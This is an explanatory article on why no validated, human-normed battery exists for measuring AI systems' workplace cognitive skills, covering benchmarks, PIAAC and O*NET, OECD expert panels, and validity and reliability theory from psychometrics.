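# The lack of validated cognitive tests for AI systems and the problem of measuring general machine intelligence

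## What the missing test would measure

Psychologists have measured people's mental abilities with standardised tests for more than a century. AI developers mostly test their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare one system with another. Hundreds of benchmarks exist, in fields such as mathematics, programming, law and medicine. But there does not seem to be a set of tests that compares AI systems with human adults on the mental skills people use in paid work, and that comes with evidence for what its scores mean. To judge how close machines are to general intelligence, or forecast when they will reach it, people need a way to interpret a score as an amount of ability.

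The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs international surveys of skills, has tried to rate AI against human abilities. Ideally, each of its rating scales would rest on formal tests with comparable results for AI systems and people, but such tests "do not yet exist for many areas", according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but the OECD relies on expert judgement for social interaction and creativity, which lack formal assessments.

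Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made a similar complaint in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They wanted to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), and found that existing efforts miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. In a post of the same title announcing a contest for new tests, Google named five abilities where the company thought the gap in testing was widest: learning, attention, social cognition, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning.

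### From a raw score to a place among people

A cognitive test is a set of items meant to measure one ability, and a battery is a set of such tests that together cover a range of abilities. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is a battery, and Digit Span is one of its tests. In the fourth edition, from 2008, the examiner reads out strings of digits at about one digit per second. The person repeats them in the same order in the first part, in reverse in the second, and in ascending order in the third. The strings come in pairs and grow longer, and a part ends when the person fails both strings of a pair. The raw score is the number of correct strings, at most 48.

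A raw score of 30 correct strings means little by itself, so the publisher gave the battery to 2,200 people in the United States, aged 16 to 90, who resembled the country's population in sex, education, ethnicity and region. It then printed tables, called norms, of how each age group did. The examiner uses the norms to convert the raw score into a scaled score, which has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 within the person's age group, and then combines Digit Span with an arithmetic subtest into a working memory index with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An index of 115 is one standard deviation above the mean, which is roughly the 84th percentile in a normal distribution.

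Examiners almost always give this test to measure working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, rather than skill at repeating digits. They can't observe working memory directly, and psychologists call such an unobserved quality a construct. Concluding that someone who repeats long strings of digits has a good working memory is an interpretation, and the test's publisher should give users evidence for it, such as agreement with other tests of the same construct.

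MMLU, for some years one of the most widely quoted AI benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects and is scored as the percentage answered correctly. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue that a score of 85% on MMLU carries some signal about overall performance, but doesn't explain why the system failed the items it failed or show how it will do on questions unlike these. They compare the score to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85% of all attempts without knowing the heights. If we knew that the athlete clears two metres and reliably fails above it, we could predict failure at three. Most benchmarks lack an equivalent of the heights, because their makers group items under headings such as "programming" or "question answering" and rarely record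 which abilities an item requires or how much of each.

Percentages from different benchmarks also can't be ranked by their distance from human performance, because a percentage doesn't show how well people would do on the same questions. According to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026), OpenAI reported 97.6% for its model GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched a benchmark at the other extreme of difficulty, Humanity's First Exam. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) introduced its 544 prompts as a test of reliability. The prompts ask a system to do things like count the blocks in a picture or read a sign, and the aim is to get them right every time. The best result given in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the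 Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) was 92.4%, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Almost no adult could match the FrontierMath score, while most adults may well beat the lower score on Humanity's First Exam.

A human baseline, meaning the scores of a described sample of people on the same tasks, makes it possible to compare an AI system with people. When the sample represents a population, the baseline amounts to norms. Some AI benchmarks have a baseline. ARC-AGI-3, for example, compares AI systems with people on one kind of task, unfamiliar puzzle environments that a player must work out without instructions. The AGI Society, citing the benchmark's makers, reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

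Burnell and colleagues describe how to make such a comparison for a range of abilities. Researchers would recruit a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and give them the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. They would then calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each ability. This follows the logic of the Wechsler norms, with the AI system as another test taker. The result depends on who is in the sample. A system at the 50th percentile of this group would probably rank higher among all adults and lower among working accountants. The OECD concedes that its own scales compare AI sometimes with average people and sometimes with experts, so "human-level" is unclear unless the comparison group is specified.

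*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 human psychological tasks to 54 open-weight language models. In the digit span task, the models correctly repeated 75.0% of nine-digit lists in forward order, compared with 32.7% for people. They correctly reversed only 61.1% of three-digit lists, compared with 96.1% for people. The digits stayed visible to the models throughout, so the researchers do not interpret these scores as measures of memory capacity. The comparison is also limited because no single group of people had taken all 13 tasks. The human figures come from separate studies, which provide a baseline for each task but no norms for the full set.

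### Two meanings of AGI

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society, which has a research conference and a journal, pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

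Part of the trouble is that the term "AGI" has two senses. In the cognitive sense, AGI is AI that matches the range of human mental abilities. Google DeepMind uses the term this way, and the OECD's usage is similar but includes social abilities. In the economic sense, AGI is AI that can do most paid work, by whatever means. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, one of the older proposals on the AGI Society's list, fits the economic sense because a machine passes it by doing the jobs that people ordinarily hold. The earliest use of the term that Burnell and colleagues trace, by Mark Gubrud in 1997, combined the two senses. He described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that could be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

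A system could meet one sense of general intelligence without meeting the other. It might do most paid work while remaining poor at some mental ability that few jobs draw on, or that software around the model can make up for, as a notebook makes up for a bad memory. It could also equal the median adult on every mental ability and still be unable to do most jobs. The median adult cannot audit a bank or rewire a house without training, and rewiring a house also requires hands.

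A test of the cognitive skills that adults use at work falls between the cognitive and economic senses of AGI. Like a test of AGI in the cognitive sense, it measures abilities rather than finished products. But its list of abilities comes from what jobs require, so it may leave out parts of human cognition that matter elsewhere in life. It also doesn't fully test for AGI in the economic sense, because doing a job also takes specialist knowledge, often a body, and someone accountable for the result. A high score would therefore be only partial evidence of AGI in either sense.

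The missing test would have to cover basic abilities that hiring tests take for granted. Prunty and colleagues observe that hiring tests concentrate on what separates one applicant from another, on the assumption that every adult has the same basic perception, reasoning and communication skills. That assumption works reasonably well for people, but an AI system may know more facts than any applicant and still lack an ability that no interviewer would think to check.

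The results would already have a use. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the OECD's ratings of AI in nine cognitive, social and physical domains with the requirements of occupations to estimate which jobs are closest to what AI can do. Where no suitable test supports a rating, the estimate for the job depends on expert judgement.

### What is missing, exactly

It would be false to say that nobody can test AI systems, or that nobody has compared them with people. Benchmarks are plentiful, some have human baselines, and several research groups have proposed batteries. The claim that holds up is narrower. As of December 2026 there appears to be no battery for AI systems that meets all of these conditions:

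1. Its tests cover the range of cognitive skills that adults use in paid work.
2. It has human norms, from people who took the same tests under comparable conditions.
3. There is evidence for what its scores mean when the test taker is an AI system, including what they imply about performance at work.

There are candidates for the missing test if one condition is dropped. Prunty and colleagues come closest on working skills. They chose 18 abilities for their relevance to general workplace activity, asked 410 employees which of these their own work needs most, and estimated profiles for six AI systems on a reduced set of dimensions. Each benchmark item gets a demand level from 0 to 5 for each ability, where level 1 is loosely something most adults could meet and level 5 something only a small minority could. However, they do not claim that the levels match fixed proportions of the population,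 which is what norms would provide.

Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, have a careful design for comparing AI systems with humans, but they illustrate it only with profiles of three hypothetical systems. They also say that empirical work has yet to show how a weakness in one of their ten faculties affects performance on practical tasks.

Test batteries with excellent norms, such as the Wechsler scale, have existed for decades, and the OECD tests the skills of adults in many countries. The norms for these tests, and the evidence for what their scores mean, apply to human test takers. The third condition is included because the scores may not mean the same thing for a machine. The OECD notes that researchers have occasionally given its assessments to AI systems, but it sees the assessments mainly as inspiration for new tests.

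None of the organizations quoted here makes the whole claim in one sentence. The OECD refers to "many areas", not all, and its published ratings date from November 2024. Google DeepMind's statement is about general intelligence, not jobs. The AGI Society lists many tests and says only that none is generally accepted. The claim that no validated test exists is based on these statements and the shortcomings of the closest existing tests, and a single counterexample would refute it. The lack of a test also doesn't show how capable AI systems are. A system could already exceed most adults on every skill that office work requires without having a validated score to show it.

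The OECD's timetable is some further evidence that no finished test battery exists. It planned a first workshop in 2026 to discuss where new tests are needed, with initial development to follow in 2027, so it probably did not know of one.

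## The skills adults use at work and how far AI tests cover them

A test of the cognitive skills adults use in paid work has to start from a list of those skills. Researchers usually take the list from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, or from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, part of the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). O\*NET describes nearly every kind of paid work in the United States but contains no test. The survey has tested adults in many countries, but on only three skills.

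### How O\*NET describes a job

An O\*NET entry lists the occupation's tasks in short statements, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" for accountants. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI and the demand for labour, scored all 19,265 statements for how far each involves doing something rather than checking it. The database also lists 41 general work activities that recur across occupations, such as getting information. It includes 35 skills that people acquire through training and practice, such as negotiation, and 52 abilities, which are more lasting traits such as written comprehension or manual dexterity. The abilities are closest to the constructs psychologists test, though only 21 of them are cognitive.

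For every occupation, trained analysts rate each skill and ability on importance, from 1 to 5, and on level, meaning how much of it the job needs, from 0 to 7. Speaking, for example, is important for both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers need a higher level of it. The level scale includes examples for reference. For written comprehension, understanding road signs is a 2, an apartment lease is a 4, and a manual for repairing missile guidance systems is a 6.

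These ratings are judgements about jobs rather than measurements of workers. An analyst can rate a job at level 4 for written comprehension, but O\*NET has no test for that level, such as a set of questions about leases. It also has no pass mark and no record of how people in the job would score. Common sense has no entry in O\*NET.

An O\*NET entry also averages over jobs that share a title but differ in content, which can affect estimates of what machines could replace. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used O\*NET to estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Later studies of individual jobs found 9% across 21 countries and 14% across 32, according to the literature review in the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). These studies also covered more countries and had finer data on hard-to-automate tasks, so the switch from occupations to jobs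 may explain only part of the gap.

### An accountant's work, ability by ability

O\*NET rates abilities for a whole occupation and doesn't record which abilities each task requires. The pairings of tasks and abilities below are therefore a plausible interpretation of an accountant's work, not O\*NET data.

| Task | Abilities it draws on | Nearest AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare adjusting journal entries | Number facility, deductive reasoning | Mathematics benchmarks; the accounting questions in MMLU |
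| Examine financial statements for errors | Written comprehension, problem sensitivity | Reading benchmarks, for comprehension only |
| Look for waste, weak controls or fraud | Inductive reasoning, problem sensitivity | Puzzle benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3, for inductive reasoning |
| Discuss financial matters with company officials | Oral comprehension, oral expression | Speech benchmarks; Sotopia, a set of simulated social encounters |
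| Report findings to management | Written expression | Work samples, in which graders judge a finished document |

Problem sensitivity is O\*NET's term for noticing that something is wrong or likely to go wrong, whether or not one can fix it. Accountants need it constantly. Benchmark questions usually point out the problem, so a system could answer them all correctly without showing that it would have noticed the problems on its own.

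The other abilities look better covered, but the tests in the right-hand column mostly give a percentage of correct answers or a grade, not a position on O\*NET's 0-to-7 scale. MMLU's accounting questions also mix knowledge of accounting rules with reading and arithmetic. Prunty and colleagues try to supply a comparable scale, for a different list of abilities, by assigning demand levels to benchmark items.

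### What PIAAC measures

PIAAC has the test items and human scores that O\*NET lacks. About 250,000 adults aged 16 to 65 in 39 countries and economies took part in its first cycle, between 2011 and 2018. The survey tested literacy, numeracy and "problem solving in technology-rich environments", or solving problems with computers. The second cycle, whose first results came out in December 2024, replaced the computer test with a test of adaptive problem solving.

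The questions use materials like those adults see at work and at home, such as job postings, web pages, budgets and graphs. In one numeracy question, test-takers see a salesperson's log of miles driven and work out how much the firm owes her for the last trip. To find the answer, they multiply the miles by the rate per mile and add a fixed daily allowance.

The OECD places questions and people on the same 500-point scale using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers together. A person has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question at their own point on the scale. The OECD reports results in six levels, from below Level 1 to Level 5. An adult in the middle of Level 2 can correctly answer 92% of Level 1 questions, about two-thirds of Level 2 questions and 26% of Level 3 questions. If the questions worked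 the same way for machines, an AI system's answers would place it on the same scale as adults from 39 countries.

The skills in the survey matter in most jobs. Three-quarters of US workers use literacy every day at work, according to Elliott (2018). But the literacy test involves no writing, and none of the questions come from an occupation's specialised tasks. *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) lists common sense, expert reasoning, vision, physical movement and social interaction among the work skills that PIAAC does not assess. PIAAC would cover much of the accountant's reading and arithmetic, but not searching for fraud, talking with officials or writing the report.

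### Experts in place of a test

In 2016, Elliott carried out a study for the OECD, the first of two in which computer scientists judged whether AI could answer PIAAC questions. No AI system took the test in either study. The OECD had no reason to expect that anyone had built a system for PIAAC's mix of prose, tables, charts and pictures. Benchmark results couldn't replace a direct test, because benchmarks existed mainly where researchers were already working and left out tasks that were far too easy or too hard for systems at the time. But experts could estimate how existing techniques would do after some adaptation.

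In 2016 the panel of 11 computer scientists met for two days and answered yes, maybe or no for each question in all three skills. Elliott combined their answers with survey data on workers and concluded that 62% of workers in OECD countries used the PIAAC skills daily at a proficiency that computers were close to reproducing. Another 13% used them daily at a higher proficiency, and 25% did not use them daily. He cautioned that he was not forecasting employment, since jobs also need other skills and new production technology often takes decades to spread.

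The follow-up began in 2021 with another panel of 11 experts, six of them from the first panel. It dropped problem solving and kept 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions. The experts imagined a research team with one year and one million dollars to adapt current techniques. For each question, they rated their confidence that the resulting system could answer it, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. They then saw the group's ratings and discussed them for four hours, but none changed a rating afterwards.

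The OECD counted a question as solvable by AI if most of the experts with a definite opinion thought AI could answer it. On this measure, AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions, up from 55% in 2016. The average adult answers about 50%.

| Difficulty of literacy question | AI, 2016 panel | AI, 2021 panel | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
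| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 20% |

The AI and adult columns measure slightly different things. The adult figure is the rate of correct answers among people who took the test, while the AI figure comes from a majority vote of experts. If six experts in ten thought AI could answer each question, AI would score 100%. Agreement on literacy was fairly good, with an average majority of 78%, but one rating in five was "maybe" or "don't know". The rise since 2016 is plausible given the progress of language models in those years, but the statistical support is thin. The difference between the two panels' average ratings had a p-value of 0.08, which the OECD calls significant but which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

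The experts disagreed so much about numeracy that the OECD brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning, who also disagreed. Of the 15 people who eventually rated numeracy, five gave AI average scores of about 20% or less and four gave it 80% or more. On only 18 of the 56 questions did two-thirds of those with a definite opinion agree. Nobody believed that AI had become worse at arithmetic, but the majority vote gave it 66%, 14 percentage points lower than in 2016.

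Much of the disagreement was about what kind of system to imagine. Experts who imagined a narrow program for each type of question gave high ratings, while those who imagined one system that could handle any question of the sort gave low ones. Vasile Rus, who served on both panels, lowered his average numeracy rating from 70% in 2016 to 2% in 2021, explaining that he had assumed a more general system the second time. Four of the six experts who served on both panels raised their numeracy ratings, so even the direction of change depended on which experts were on the panel. The four specialists disagreed for another reason. The field was moving so fast that their ratings depended on whether they considered the techniques of that month or those a team could have within its year.

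Both studies are now dated. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about two months after the specialists gave their ratings. General-purpose systems that handle text, images and calculation together have since become common, so the experts no longer need to imagine the general system they argued about. The OECD has gone on to build broader indicators of AI capability.

The follow-up panel also expected AI to answer every literacy and numeracy question by 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on research-level mathematics make that forecast more plausible but don't confirm it. Most adults find it easy to answer a PIAAC question about the number of bottles in a picture, but the 2016 panel gave AI its lowest rating on that question because packaging hides many of the bottles. Humanity's First Exam still includes counting objects in pictures, and even GPT-6.2 Astra scored less than 100% on the exam.

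### Abilities as a middle layer

In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Songül Tolan and colleagues (2021) tried to connect existing benchmarks to jobs instead of asking experts to predict test answers. They linked 59 kinds of work task, taken from surveys of workers and O\*NET, to 328 AI benchmarks through 14 cognitive abilities. These abilities were drawn from psychology, animal cognition and AI research, and included visual processing, navigation, communication and metacognition. Experts from several disciplines judged which abilities each task requires and which each benchmark tests. An occupation counts as more exposed to AI if its tasks need abilities that are studied a lot in AI research. In the OECD's summary of the results, exposure was relatively high for well-paid occupations such as medical doctors and low for drivers and cleaners.

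The method assumes that an ability is the same thing in a job and in an AI benchmark. A robot that finds its way through a simulated building and a courier who finds an unmarked back entrance both "navigate", but success at one may predict little about the other. The study also tracks progress by counting research output about benchmarks, such as papers, news items and blog posts, instead of using scores. An ability can therefore rank high because many people are working on it, even if they are doing so because AI systems are bad at it. The result is better evidence of where AI research was heading around 2020 than of what AI systems could do.

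*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) uses estimates of AI capability instead of research activity. It scores AI on O\*NET's ability categories using benchmarks such as MMLU and reports on the use of AI in companies. An occupation's score is the average of the AI scores for its abilities, weighted by importance. This average can be high even when AI lacks an ability the job requires. Suppose a job needs only three abilities, with importance 5, 4 and 3, and an AI system scores 0.9 on the first two and 0 on the third. The weighted average is (5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0) / 12, or 0.675, but the system can't do the job at all if the third ability is indispensable.

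The study partly corrects for this by raising the scores of tasks that resemble benchmarks, such as data entry, and lowering those of tasks that need physical or interpersonal work. The correction relies on the wording of the tasks because an average of ability scores doesn't show which missing ability would be enough to make an AI fail a task.

### Which jobs the benchmarks come from

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined the kinds of work that benchmarks contain, rather than the abilities they test. They collected 43 benchmarks, each with at least some work-related tasks, for a total of 72,342 tasks. The benchmarks were for AI agents, which are systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser. Question sets like MMLU don't test agents in this sense.

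The researchers built two classifications of work from O\*NET and compared them with employment and pay across all 1,016 US occupations. The first sorts work by field, from 23 job families down to occupations and their tasks, 5,806 of which involve a computer. The second sorts it by 41 general work activities, which the researchers call skills. They use "skill" to mean a sequence of actions toward a goal, such as getting information, not a mental capacity.

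Many benchmarks repeat similar tasks, so the researchers drew examples in small batches until new batches added almost no new fields or activities. This left 10,288 tasks. They gave the language model GPT-5 the classifications and each task's instructions, and had it choose every field and activity that applied. They then compared the number of tasks in each field and activity with US employment and pay. For activities, they weighted employment by O\*NET's importance ratings.

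Benchmark tasks turned out to be heavily concentrated in the computer and mathematical family, mostly as programming. That family accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields are also largely digital but hardly appear:

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

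AI tests also rarely cover low-paid work such as personal care. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' preference for tasks that are easy to write down and whose results are easy to check. They grant that better programming could help AI in other fields, because software does much of the work there.

Among work activities, benchmarks likewise concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment after weighting. (The paper elsewhere puts their combined share at less than 5%, but these figures add up to 5.5%.) Benchmarks give very little attention to activities that involve other people, although most jobs include them.

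The researchers also used published runs to see how success changes with the number of steps in a task. Even in software, where agents did best, success fell sharply as tasks grew longer. In most fields outside computing, business and office work, the benchmarks had few or no tasks of more than six steps, so they provided little evidence about longer work. The study dates from March 2026, and the runs predate models such as GPT-6 Astra, so its findings about the agents will become outdated sooner than its findings about the benchmarks.

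A language model sorted the tasks, finding a field for 91.2% of the examples and an activity for 95.5%. Two people checked a random sample of 90 examples, only about two per benchmark, and the paper reports agreement of 90.9% for fields and 89.3% for activities. An error rate near 10% is too small to account for the concentration on programming, but it is about thirty times the share for legal work, and a few dozen misclassified examples could double that share.

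The model also worked from written instructions, which often omit activities that the work requires. For example, a request to fix a spreadsheet may not mention having to ask a colleague first what the columns mean.

### Covering a task and measuring a skill

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%). A family or activity counts as covered once a single example maps to it, so a benchmark with one task of each kind would reach 100%. The high figure for activities therefore doesn't show that AI tests measure most of the skills used at work. GDPval, a set of 220 tasks modelled on paid work, has the widest coverage of activities, at 58.5%.

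Wang and colleagues distinguish relevance from representativeness and note that many benchmarks simplify the work they imitate. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how people use AI across occupations, notes that benchmarks of occupational tasks are handcrafted and may not resemble what users really ask for. More realistic tasks would fix this, but they still might not measure a skill.

A single task can cover several work activities. For example, an agent may have to find an employee's receipts, total them, enter the sum in a form and write to the employee about a missing one. If the agent fails, the score doesn't show whether it misread a receipt, added wrongly or didn't notice that one was missing. If it succeeds, it has shown that it can do each part at the difficulty of this task, but not whether it can handle harder cases. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 32.6% of tasks involve four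 or more activities and 27.0% involve only one.

To measure a skill, test makers need several items that require increasing amounts of it and little else, such as Digit Span's longer and longer strings of digits. They also need evidence that test takers fail because they lack that skill. PIAAC's bottle question meets this standard reasonably well for adults, because nearly all of them can see the bottles. For the AI systems of 2016, it tested object recognition, although its place in the numeracy scale had not changed.

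Testing AI systems on the skills adults use at work is useful when a firm wants to know how a system will handle work that was not in a trial, such as next year's accounts under a new tax rule. If the firm only wants the system to prepare journal entries, it learns more from a trial with journal entries than from any test of number facility.

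## What it means to validate a test

A firm that plans to give next year's accounts to an AI system needs reason to believe that the system's test score is relevant to work it has not yet done. Psychologists call the search for such reasons validation. They have disagreed since the 1950s about what validation involves, which affects what would count as a validated test for machines.

### Validating an interpretation

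Early test makers mostly judged a test by how well it predicted an outcome they cared about, such as sales. They gave the test to a group of people, measured the outcome separately, and calculated the correlation between the two. The outcome is called the criterion. This method works if everyone accepts the criterion, but there is no outcome that everyone would accept as the true amount of someone's working memory.

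In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl proposed a way to validate tests of qualities that cannot be observed directly. For example, a theory of working memory predicts that people with more of it do better at mental arithmetic, and that a distracting second task lowers scores. If Digit Span scores behave this way, the results support both the theory and the claim that the test measures working memory. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test may measure something else, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that researchers validate a rule for drawing inferences from a test, rather than the test itself.

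Their paper treated construct validity as one of four types. The others were content validity, meaning that the items fairly sample a subject, and two types for predicting a criterion, either at the time of the test or later. In 1989 Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, a large US test maker, argued that all four are evidence about the same thing, what a score means. He described two ways an interpretation can fail. A test can leave out part of the construct, as a test of accounting ability would if it never asked anyone to look for fraud. Scores can also depend on something outside the construct, as mathematics scores do when the questions are hard to read.

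Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned this approach into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a test writes down each step in the reasoning from the answers to the decision, then looks for evidence for each step. Suppose a firm gives an AI system 200 accounting questions, and the system does well, so the firm lets it post journal entries without review. The firm is assuming that the grading was right, that the system would do about as well on another 200 such questions, that success on questions carries over to real ledgers, and that the firm can tolerate the remaining errors. Adding 10,000 questions of the same kind would make the score more precise but wouldn't show whether that success carries over to real ledgers.

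The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the profession's rules, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, calling the Wechsler scale valid makes little sense without saying what it is valid for. Anyone who interprets its scores in a new way has to justify the new interpretation, if necessary with new evidence, and giving the scale to a language model is clearly a new use.

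Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected this definition in 2004. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the test, and evidence is only the means of discovering it. Their definition rules out some tests that predict well. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Shoe size can therefore predict vocabulary scores, but it is not a valid measure of vocabulary, because a larger vocabulary does not cause larger feet.

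For some uses of AI, the choice between the two views hardly matters. A firm could establish that a score predicts bookkeeping errors without settling whether reasoning ability is a real attribute of the system. But someone who says that a system reasons as well as the median adult is claiming that it has a certain amount of that attribute. Borsboom's conditions seem right for that claim. They are harder to meet, because a correlation between scores and useful work would not be enough.

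### Five kinds of evidence

The *Standards* list five sources of validity evidence. A validation study rarely needs all of them, and which ones it needs depends on the intended interpretation of the scores. Test makers developed all five for human test takers, and some need adapting for machines.

Evidence based on test content concerns whether the items cover the construct and nothing else. Experts usually compare the items with a written plan of what the test should contain. An AI benchmark needs the same comparison, but questions that suit people may leave out what machines find hard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a language model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers. Exams for people also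 seldom repeat a question in different words, though small changes in wording can change a language model's answer.

Evidence based on response processes concerns how test takers arrive at their answers. Psychologists collect it by asking people to think aloud or by timing their responses. An AI system may have seen test items in its training data, a problem called contamination, and can then answer from memory a question that was meant to require reasoning. Researchers can check for this by changing details that shouldn't matter. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically. Many models also write out their reasoning, much as people think aloud, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the written steps need not match the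 computation that produced the answer.

Evidence about internal structure shows whether a test's items relate to one another as the theory predicts. People who get one working memory item right should tend to get other working memory items right, and their results on working memory items should be less closely related to their results on vocabulary items. Finding such patterns takes many test takers. In a study of AI systems the test takers are models, and fifty models, many of them versions of one another, provide less information than fifty unrelated adults. A pattern found in people may also not hold for machines, which is part of the problem of measurement invariance.

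A test's scores can be compared with a criterion such as job performance. For an AI system, the criterion might be the share of its reports that a firm's accountants accept without changes. Scores can also be compared with those from other tests. They should agree with tests of the same construct (convergent evidence) and agree less with tests of different constructs (discriminant evidence). A new reasoning benchmark, for example, should rank models much as other reasoning benchmarks do, and its ranking should agree less with that of a factual knowledge benchmark.

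The last source, the consequences of testing, is the most disputed, because a test can have bad effects and still measure what it should. Under the *Standards*, a bad effect counts against validity if it comes from a fault in the test, such as a missing part of the construct. In AI, using a test can also make it less valid. Once customers compare models by a score, developers have a reason to raise it by whatever means work. Kearns cites a study which found that companies' selective reporting of results distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

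### Reliability

None of this evidence can look strong if the scores are unstable. Reliability is how consistent scores are across repeated measurements. In classical test theory, an observed score is the sum of a true score and random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. It ranges from 0 to 1. Psychologists estimate it by giving a test twice, comparing halves of a test, or, for ratings, comparing two raters.

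Random error makes two measures look less related than they are. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

If an ability and job performance truly correlate at 0.50, but the test has a reliability of 0.80 and the performance ratings 0.60, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.35. They can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Research on hiring usually corrects only for error in the performance ratings, because an employer has to choose people using the test with its errors.

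A reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high every morning is very reliable.

AI scores vary for reasons that have no close parallel in people. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Scores also depend on how the tester phrases the instructions and extracts the answer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its rankings of models with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, on the 14 benchmarks and three models that the two had in common. On ten benchmarks the average rank correlation was 0.74. On the other four, where a program looks for an exact match in a freely written answer, it was only 0.25, probably because HELM showed the models some solved examples first and the newer study did not. With three models, swapping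 two neighbours moves a rank correlation from 1 to 0.5, so both averages are rough. But if a change in prompting can reorder the models, their order on those four benchmarks is weak evidence of their abilities.

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, a reader can't tell whether a lead of two percentage points would appear again in a second run.

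### Cognitive tests and job performance

The most studied link between cognitive tests and work is the one between general cognitive ability and job performance in people. In 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized research on hiring methods and put the correlation at 0.51. In 2022, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, lowered the estimate to 0.31. Most of the difference comes from one statistical correction.

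Schmidt and Hunter's figure of 0.51 is for jobs of medium complexity and comes from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery. The US Employment Service compared scores on the battery with supervisors' ratings of workers in more than 700 studies over several decades, and Hunter used 515 of the earlier ones. The average observed correlation for medium-complexity jobs was 0.28. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60 for the ratings. Dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 to correct for this gives 0.36.

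Hunter then corrected for range restriction. Employers have performance ratings only for people they hired, and the people they hired may differ less in ability than the people who applied. If everyone in a firm has a similar test score, the scores can't predict much about who performs best, even if they would have been a good guide to choosing among the applicants. To correct for this, researchers need the ratio of the spread (standard deviation) of scores among applicants to the spread among workers, which they call U. The standard formula is

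corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

where r is the correlation among workers. Hunter estimated U at 1.5. With r at 0.36 the formula gives about 0.50, close to the 0.51 he arrived at.

Sackett and colleagues do not believe that U could have been so large. Most of the studies tested people who already had the job, and in the others the Employment Service kept the scores from employers, so nobody was hired on the test. Hiring could have narrowed the range of scores only indirectly, through another method, such as an interview, that favours high scorers. To produce a U of 1.5, that method would have to correlate at 0.80 or more with the test, but the highest correlations they could find between different hiring methods were around 0.50. At 0.50, workers' scores keep at least 90% of the applicants' spread unless the employer takes fewer than about one applicant in ten. Sackett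 and colleagues therefore dropped the correction, combined the Employment Service data for all jobs with two European meta-analyses, and got 0.31.

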